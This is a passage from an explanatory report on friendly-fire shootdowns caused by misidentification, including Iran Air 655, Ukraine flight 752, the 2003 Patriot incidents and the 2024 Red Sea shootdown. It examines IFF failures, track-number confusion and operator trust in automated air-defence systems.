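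The alternative is to keep track of where one's own drones are. *Avoiding Fratricide* cites a computer simulation of ground combat in which either perfect IFF or perfect knowledge of the tactical situation eliminated friendly fire. Real knowledge is never perfect, but a drone's operator usually knows roughly where it is and could tell nearby air defences, without the drone having to answer a radio challenge. The method fails when the drone loses contact with its operator, or when the operator and the gunners belong to units that don't talk to each other.

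Designers could also go back to marking the echo. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* lists several ways to do this, most of them only concepts in 1993, such as reflectors that stand out on a high-resolution radar and deliberate vibrations that show up on a radar that measures movement. A reflector is light and cheap and needs no key, but it has the same weakness as the US Navy's rotating rods, because an enemy who captures one drone can fit the same reflector to his own.

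## Airliners taken for attackers in 1988 and 2020

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300, with two missiles over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had sent the same civil transponder code since take-off. The cruiser had received that code and tracked the aircraft climbing steadily, but its crew believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter in a dive.

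Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report, compares the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis system. The tapes hold the radar data, the transponder replies and most of the operators' button presses. They match the testimony that the aircraft was heading for the ship, but not the testimony about its transponder code, altitude or speed.

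### An enemy by default

The *Vincennes* was in the Gulf to protect shipping during the war between Iran and Iraq. Iraq had hit an American frigate, the *Stark*, by mistake the year before, and new rules allowed commanders to fire without waiting to be shot at. In late June Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Intelligence staff had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. When the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, some of which had fired on its helicopter.

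Crews had orders to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", the grade next to "hostile" on the five-step scale in the first section. They needed positive identification before declaring an aircraft hostile, unless it attacked or showed intent to attack.

The crew had few ways to rule out an aircraft as a threat. Their orders described suicide attack as the most serious threat, most likely from a craft that seemed to behave normally until the last moment. An airliner could therefore keep to its airway, send a civil code and still not be labelled friendly. The Fogarty report accepts this reasoning and suggests that only an aircraft above 25,000 feet would probably escape suspicion. Air traffic control had assigned flight 655 to 14,000 feet. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, decided afterwards to correct the order that gave everything from Iran the same label.

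### Seven minutes on tape

The flight was due to leave at 06:20 GMT and took off at 06:47. It stayed inside its airway, which was 20 nautical miles wide, but flew about three miles from the centreline. A large screen in front of the captain's air-defence adviser showed the airway as a single line, and the ship's crew were used to airliners that flew exactly along the centreline.

The table sets the ship's recordings beside what the crew reported then or remembered later. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

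| Time (GMT) | Ship's recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet, civil code 6760 | "Unknown assumed enemy"; the identification supervisor remembers code 6675 |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The supervisor looks at the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, still 6760 | Military code 1100; "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | "F-14" again, now to headquarters; one officer suggests an airliner |
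| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | One operator remembers a descent between 25 and 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | Reports of falling altitude begin at about 15 miles |
| 06:54:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | About 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots; first missile hits | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

The recorded heights are hard to doubt, because the ship's radar and the airliner's own transponder replies both showed the aircraft climbing throughout. Witnesses on the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had also seen it climb. The aircraft passed through 7,800 feet again as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit, and Fogarty traced one man's memory of that figure to this moment.

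Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the aircraft was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and his own defences became less effective within 10 miles. Waiting therefore became more dangerous as the aircraft approached, and he had to decide whether to fire without having identified it. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

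### A code from somewhere else

The "F-14" label came mainly from a single reading on the identification supervisor's display. At about 06:50 he saw code 1100 in Mode II, a military transponder setting. Intelligence reports had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment.

According to Fogarty, the reply was real but came from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which his display accepted replies stayed near the airfield because he had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered the challenge, and the supervisor would have read its code as the airliner's. Nobody established which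 aircraft it was. The main Aegis system, which tied each reply to a track, never recorded Mode II from the airliner.

The supervisor announced the code, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on a large screen. Several men also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14, although the operator there denied it. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. By then the crew had already told headquarters about an approaching fighter. Much of the apparent agreement came from people repeating one reading. Ralston's method cannot correct this kind of double counting if it treats the reports as independent.

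Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the report that mistaking the aircraft for an F-14 had not been critical. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the default label did more harm than the stray code. But the F-14 label did affect what people did, since headquarters agreed to an attack on a fighter and the ship addressed some of its warnings to a fighter.

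### Warnings and silence

The *Vincennes* sent warnings on two distress channels, one military and one civil. The first warning on the military channel, at 06:49, addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" and gave its course, speed and altitude. Later ones addressed an "Iranian fighter" and an "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard those would have had little reason to think they were meant for him.

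*Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, in the Los Angeles Times, summarises the inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, which found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for flight 655. This was probably the last request on the civil channel, which the *Sides* sent in the final minute or so, because no other request in Fogarty's timeline quotes a transponder code. ICAO also found that the *Vincennes* could not listen to the pilot's conversation with air traffic controllers. American ships in the Gulf had one suitable radio each, which they kept on the civil distress channel, and retuning it could take an hour.

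*Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) records that the airliner's crew were properly qualified, with no indication of physical or psychological problems. Fogarty thought they were silent because they were probably not monitoring the distress channel, as they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres.

Rogers and his superiors nevertheless treated silence as evidence of an attacker. In its briefing for ships entering the Gulf, the Navy had warned that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military channel. If military and commercial aircraft are equally likely to stay silent, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds of an attack. But an Iranian P-3, a military patrol plane, did answer a challenge from the *Vincennes* that same morning and promised to keep away.

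The American crews had little experience of challenging airliners. Of the 150 challenges their ships issued in the month before the shooting, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. Complying with a challenge could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways crew acknowledged a challenge from the frigate *Halyburton*, turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civil aircraft.

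The orders suggested other ways to attract a pilot's attention, starting with locking the ship's fire-control radar onto the aircraft. A fighter pilot might notice the lock-on and turn away. Airliners normally carry no equipment to detect it, so an airline pilot would fly on, which would look like defiance to the ship's crew.

### One aircraft, two track numbers

The report that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain, and later analysts have looked for the cause in the track numbers. The ships shared their tracks over a radio data network called Link 11. The Fogarty report's own timeline contains these steps:

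1. At 06:47 the *Vincennes* detects the airliner and shares it as track 4474.
2. At 06:48 the *Sides* detects the same airliner and shares it as track 4131.
3. The computer on the *Vincennes* works out that the two tracks are one aircraft. It adopts 4131 and tells the network to drop 4474.
4. At 06:51 a British destroyer, HMS *Manchester*, joins the network and transmits a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, as track 4474.
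5. At 06:52 an operator on the *Vincennes* calls up 4474 for five seconds. It now shows an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots.
6. Forty seconds later the number disappears from the system.

The computer kept tracking the airliner, with its history, under 4131. But anyone who still knew the airliner as 4474 could look up that number and get correct data on a different aircraft. For that person, the reused number worked as an accidental label reset, because it replaced the evidence behind the label without warning.

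The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a much later account, says that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told that the track was descending at 450 knots, which was true of an American Navy jet. The Fogarty report's timeline does not include this question, which is decisive in the later account. The report gives the opinion that no "track crossover" occurred, because two aircraft never shared the number 4131. This does not rule out the later account, which depends on the reuse of 4474.

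In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) found support for Rogers's account of a confused track number and a second aircraft. She interviewed Rogers and used correlation and regression to compare the recorded data with what witnesses remembered. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the same school, examines the swapped track numbers as one possible explanation for the confusion over the flight path.

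The speeds fit this theory well. Crew members remembered 445 or 450 knots, close to the second aircraft's 448 and far from the airliner's 380 or so. The timing fits less well. If the number disappeared 40 seconds after somebody looked at it during the minute 06:52, it was gone by about 06:53:45, which is roughly when, according to Fogarty, the captain first received wrong altitude reports. Anyone who looked up 4474 in the last 20 seconds would have found nothing. Somebody who looked it up earlier might have become convinced that the aircraft was diving and gone on believing it.

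The tapes are not enough to settle the point, because investigators could not recover the button presses from the consoles of the captain and his closest advisers. Dotterway's comparison can show that the recollections resemble another aircraft's path, but not who asked which question.

### Scenario fulfilment and its critics

Fogarty suggested a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. He had asked Navy medical staff for help, and his report draws on the analysis of a psychiatrist and a physiologist who arrived after the formal hearing had closed.

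The suggestion mainly concerns the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports to the captain's team. After the Mode II reading he was sure the aircraft was an F-14. He had little confidence in the inexperienced officer who was supposed to coordinate air defence, and used every gap on the internal voice circuit to remind people of the threat. He reported that the aircraft was descending while his display showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser had the same figures on his console but did not check them. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

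Conditions in the room made such a mistake believable. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks. A missile operator pressed the same request button more than 20 times because the officer who had to authorise the request kept pressing the wrong buttons.

Dotterway concluded that stress had mattered less than the official diagnosis implied. In her view, the main failure was that the crew did not tell two aircraft apart, because nothing in the way they worked caught and corrected the error. Another weakness of scenario fulfilment is that it could account for almost any mistake in the expected direction, but it does not explain why the crew remembered a speed so close to the second aircraft's.

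Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which others took for the altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his display. In the last miles the range fell from 15 to 14 to 13. Anyone who heard those numbers as thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile, the rate in General Crist's summary of the false reports. Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

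The *Sides* is a rough comparison with the *Vincennes*, since her crew had the same warnings about F-14s and saw the same aircraft but were not in a gun battle. One man identified it as a "HAJ flight", a name that ships' crews often used for this scheduled service. A shipmate remembered that he and another man had reported this to a senior officer, who did not recall it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, her captain, David Carlson, judged that it was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information. His reasoning is less clear-cut in Fogarty's timeline, where he considered the aircraft no threat because it would not come close to his ship, had no detectable fighter radar, and would be poorly armed against ships even if it was an F-14.

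The senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought it probably hadn't settled the decision, while Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data, but that he had acted prudently on what people told him. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody faced discipline, and that the Navy planned to change its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and a way to make the zone for transponder replies follow the selected aircraft.

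False claims about the airliner continued after the attack. The crew of the *Vincennes* first reported shooting down an F-14. Crowe then told the public that the airliner had been diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three of Crowe's claims, according to *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, also in the Los Angeles Times.

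### Flight 752 and a misaligned radar

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for retaliation. A few hours later a unit of the Revolutionary Guards near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left the city's main airport for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its forces had shot the aircraft down by mistake.

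According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation investigators published in March 2021, the crew had moved the missile unit some hours before firing and failed to realign its direction reference, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. The aircraft therefore appeared to the operator to be approaching from the wrong direction, and he took it for a threat. He tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the order that the rules required.

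Suppose the error is 105 degrees, in round figures, and an airliner is south-east of the unit, on a bearing of 140 degrees, flying north-west on a course of 310. The display adds 105 to both numbers, so the aircraft appears to be west-south-west of the unit, on a bearing of 245, flying north-east on a course of 55. An airliner on an ordinary departure therefore seems to be approaching from a direction where the operator expects no airliners.

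Canada, which lost 55 citizens, rejected the report as incomplete. Its ministers objected that the investigators gave no hard evidence for their account and did not properly answer the most important questions: why the crew failed to realign the unit, why the operator fired without permission, and why the authorities kept the airspace open to airliners during an alert. Iran's armed forces controlled most of the evidence about the missile unit, so outsiders could not check the account as Fogarty's team had checked the Vincennes crew's testimony against the tapes.

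A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It blamed the recklessness and incompetence of Iran's civil and military authorities, including the operator's superiors. An Ontario judge had found a month earlier that the missile attack was intentional, but Iran did not contest that case.

Even if the misalignment happened as Iran described, it cannot be the whole explanation. It would have changed the aircraft's apparent bearing and course, but not its distance, height, speed or rate of climb, which still matched those of an airliner shortly after take-off.

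The *Vincennes*'s radar data were correct even though the aircraft was mislabelled, so checking the altitude on the nearest console would have shown that the aircraft was not descending. According to Iran's account, the Iranian operator would have seen the same false direction however often he checked his display. He needed to compare it with information from outside the radar, such as the known position of the airport or a bearing from another unit. The defenders of Essex had a similar problem in 1939, when their radar showed aircraft behind the station as if they were in front.

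The contrast is less sharp for the Mode II code. The supervisor's display on the *Vincennes* was also pointed at the wrong place when it picked up a reply from near the airfield. He could not have found the error by checking the display again, but the main Aegis system had the airliner's real code all along.

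## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot radar. One US Army battery's computer compared a British jet's flight path with a written rule and labelled the jet a hostile missile. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, the crew had accurate data about an airliner but misreported it to one another.

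According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job in the 2003 war was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, such as the Scud. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but this did not protect an aircraft that the computer had labelled a missile.

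### How Patriot labels a track

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes Patriot as the Army's first fully automated, software-driven air-defence weapon. Two operators control a battery's single radar and up to eight launchers from consoles in a truck-mounted shelter. Patriot can label a track hostile, unknown, friend, true friend, assumed friend or special friend. The crew can label tracks manually or have the computer do it.

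The system also has to classify each object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Classifying an object as a missile largely settles whether it is treated as friend or foe, because a crew that sees a missile heading for its radar will assume that the enemy fired it.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. It says Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the factors Patriot analysed.

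Such a rule can mislabel friendly aircraft if it is too broad. Suppose, using invented figures, that the world's anti-radiation missiles approach at 450 to 2,000 knots, but the enemy has only one type, which never flies slower than 1,200. A rule that covers every type must label any silent object descending towards the radar at more than 450 knots as a missile. A jet returning to base at 480 knots with a dead transponder would fit that rule if the battery lay on its path to the runway, but it would not fit a rule with a minimum of 1,200 knots. The broad rule protects the battery against missiles that nobody knew the enemy had, but it also mistakes more aircraft for foes.

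A separate setting, the engagement mode, determines what happens after the battery labels a target. *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes. Its author, John Hawley, is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode the operator can abort a missile in flight.

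### The loss of a British Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The aircraft, the second of a pair, was at 17,938 feet and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Both crew members died instantly.

The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display labelled an approaching aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The aircraft did not respond to an IFF challenge. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed. According to The Cove, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was labelled.

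According to the Board of Inquiry, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile themselves, so the most important automated step was labelling the target. The crew would have seen the same symbol in semi-automatic mode. If they took the missing reply as confirmation of the label, they counted the same evidence twice, because the computer had already used it to assign the label.

The Board of Inquiry found eight contributory factors:

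| Factor | Finding |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. They should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. |
| Rules of engagement | The rules were not robust enough to stop a crew firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft classified as a missile. |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Training had concentrated on generic threats, with too little on Iraqi ones or on false alarms. |
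| Autonomous operation | The battery lacked communications equipment and could not see the wider air picture. |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery could challenge aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1. |
| The Tornado's IFF | The transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the likely arcs of their missiles. |
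| Instructions to aircrew | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading. |

The Board of Inquiry was more certain about some of these factors than others, though it did not rank them. It stated that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the launch. It thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. It said a better procedure might have sent the Tornado along a different route.

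Several safeguards failed together, two of them possibly because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* handbook, a battery's own data link connects it only to Patriot units, while the battalion exchanges data with the Air Force and others. The Board of Inquiry thought a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The weak connection may also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.

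It is less clear whether the Mode 1 codes would have saved this aircraft. The Tornado most likely failed to reply because its IFF system lost power. The codes would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4, since the battery would still have received no reply if every mode had failed.

The Tornado's crew had little chance of finding the fault. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem, and the navigator checked his switches at the right times. But some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft without IFF, but the crew could only have known to use it if they knew their IFF wasn't working.

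The Board of Inquiry found that the Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, although Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated an early report that the aircraft had failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. Procedural identification could not protect the Tornado because the people who wrote the procedures had not taken the missile batteries into account.

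US Central Command gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Its investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the inquiry to Parliament, insisted that no single cause was to blame. The difference affects the remedy, because repairing one type of transponder does not change the broad rule that applies to any other aircraft that cannot reply.

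### An American fighter fires on a Patriot

A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 over Najaf, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The F-16's pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon Patriot's rules existed to protect it from. The missile destroyed the radar's dish without hurting the crew.

Government Executive reported that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the system had mistakenly identified the F-16 as a foe. The Air Force maintained that the pilot did not know the radar was American. The radar signal gave him good reason to think he was in danger, but little indication of whose radar was tracking him.

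Another F-16 pilot was unapologetic. He complained that Patriots were locking on to American aircraft "on a regular basis" and said there was now one fewer radar doing so. His remark suggests that false foe labels also affected how pilots saw the batteries.

### Launchers on standby

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

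On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, heading back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened next:

1. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the air-defence command centre.
2. The centre designated the jet's path as a missile track.
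3. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming for it and the unit it was defending.
4. The matching reports made everybody more confident, and the centre ordered two launches.

The missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. When the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, it found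 the F/A-18 instead.

If Hawley is right, a single order combined the decisions to prepare an attack and to carry it out, which American doctrine keeps separate. The standby rule also delayed the shot without correcting the false label or giving anybody new evidence about the track, so a second look would have been of little use.

The two accounts disagree about whether the operators mistook a real aircraft for a missile or saw a track with nothing behind it. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a mechanism that might connect them. Two similar radars tracking one aircraft in the same operating mode could create a false ballistic-missile target. In that case, neither battery could independently confirm what the other saw, because the presence of both radars would have helped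 cause the error. Postol called his explanation a guess, and the Defense Science Board cautioned that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch, but Central Command disciplined nobody. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and thinks the crews in both shootings did what they had learned to do. According to a copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation also found breaches of launch procedure. The article gives no details of them, which makes Hawley's defence of the crews harder to assess.

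### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth probably succeeded too. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that batteries did not fire at six other missiles, which were plainly hostile, because of where they were likely to land.

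During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, or about 2.5 million times if every unit had seen every flight once. At that number, an error rate of one in a million would have led to two or three friendly aircraft being mistaken for enemies. Hawley counts 11 engagements in total, two of them against friends. Nearly one engagement in five was therefore against the coalition's own side, even though the system almost never misjudged a friendly aircraft.

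The first of three shortfalls the panel identified was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". This was no surprise after many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support to get fixed. According to the Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, transponders had become overloaded with challenges in earlier tests, and too few aircraft had been positively identified. Logicon's *An Overview of How the IFFN Evaluation Testbed System will be Used* (1983) had already named a Patriot battery as the first live unit in a large simulation of identification problems.

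The panel also found that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", because Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft had neither the communication links to exchange data nor the means to match their tracks. Officials tended to assume that the systems did both routinely.

Finally, Patriot's operating methods did not suit the war. Its procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine missiles among many friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training as well as new orders.

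### Supervising a system that is usually right

Hawley argues that more human control is hard to achieve once a system is mostly automated. The operator's job changes from making each decision to watching for the rare bad one. A general at the Army's air-defence school described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at staying alert through long quiet periods, and each day without an error gives them less reason to check. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what the machine has been doing.

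Automation can also erode the skills operators need in an emergency. The Army briefing found that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to follow all the aircraft around them had deteriorated. Training consisted largely of what an Army board called rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with somebody at the console.

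The Army had some warning. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, while Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies, where a mistake about a track is much more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using the automatic mode. Crews switched it on against Scuds in 1991, and its apparent success made the Army complacent. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* quotes a veteran of that war who recalled radar confusing returning American B-52 bombers with Scuds.

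Hawley described the general dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he reports that one of the investigators later told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This is Hawley's own account, and he admits that his field predicts the kinds of error much better than when or how often they will happen. The Board of Inquiry, however, reached similar conclusions about trust and training from the evidence of a single shooting.

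He does not want to abolish the automatic mode. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to carry out each step of an interception, and an attack by many at once could overwhelm any crew. In these situations, operators who trust the machine too little can do as much harm as those who trust it too much. In the first section's terms, waiting soon becomes almost as harmful as letting the missile through. But this argument depends on the classification being right. A false missile label makes an attack seem more likely and waiting seem more dangerous, and both push the crew towards firing.

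Hawley proposes that crews build up trust from experience, situation by situation, with training on difficult cases. He also wants designers to test how people and software work together while there is still time to change the software. This would be slow and expensive, and he doubts that anyone can make supervision of such a system fully reliable.

### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a controller to approve a shot, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again during the campaign. The absence of further friendly-fire shootings is therefore not evidence that the batteries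 had become better at identifying aircraft. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

Britain concentrated on the aircraft. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and reply after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both measures address a fault the aircrew could not see, but neither helps if the transponder fails after the check and the crew have no other way to identify themselves to the battery.

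The US Army added oversight to the decisions leading up to a launch. It also trained operators on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the computer's labels. Hawley says that accepting that the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But training had not become much longer, and crews still moved on before they were truly proficient. In tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

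The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wrote in its report for 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Twelve years later, DOT&E was still asking the Army to test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types. It also wanted better training to prepare operators for combat and a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the type of weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for.

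The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to evolve fully into a better-connected successor, MEADS, by about 2015. In 2018 the Army was instead fielding another Patriot upgrade, which was required to improve combat identification and add Mode 5 IFF. DOT&E reported the results of the upgrade's main operational test that April in a classified document, so the public record does not show how much better the new version was at recognising friends.

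## Friendly jets shot down over the Red Sea and Kuwait

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the area for more than a year. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile struck, and the missile fired at the second jet narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

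In the Red Sea, as with the Tornado in 2003, a crew expecting missiles mistook a returning jet for one when IFF did not identify it as friendly. The Tornado's transponder had failed without its aircrew knowing. The Red Sea fault was in the firing ship's equipment, and the sailors on duty did not know about it.

The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, along with reports on three other accidents during the carrier's deployment. According to Marine Corps Times, Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the 152-page report, and many of its conclusions are blacked out.

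### A cruiser outside the plan

The cruiser *Gettysburg* commanded air defence for the strike group made up of the carrier *Truman* and its escorts. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators as finding that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a planned ten-day group exercise before the deployment was cut to two days because the East Coast was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea.

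The cruiser entered the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the strike group launched its first attack on the Houthis, which the cruiser's crew had not helped to plan. Sailors in the combat information center, where the crew monitors the sensors and directs the weapons, did not understand when the attack would happen, how the aircraft would return or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing's air-defence plan had not reached every unit. The cruiser's captain, as air-defence commander, should have approved the plan but had not fully done so.

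Without a clear schedule, the crew could make little use of procedural identification. Even a good schedule would soon have been out of date, because the Houthis responded earlier than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders switched some strike aircraft to defending the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the cruiser, told investigators that the change had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said that the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the air.

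When the jets finally headed back to the carrier, some messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the *Gettysburg* came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

### Four degraded sources

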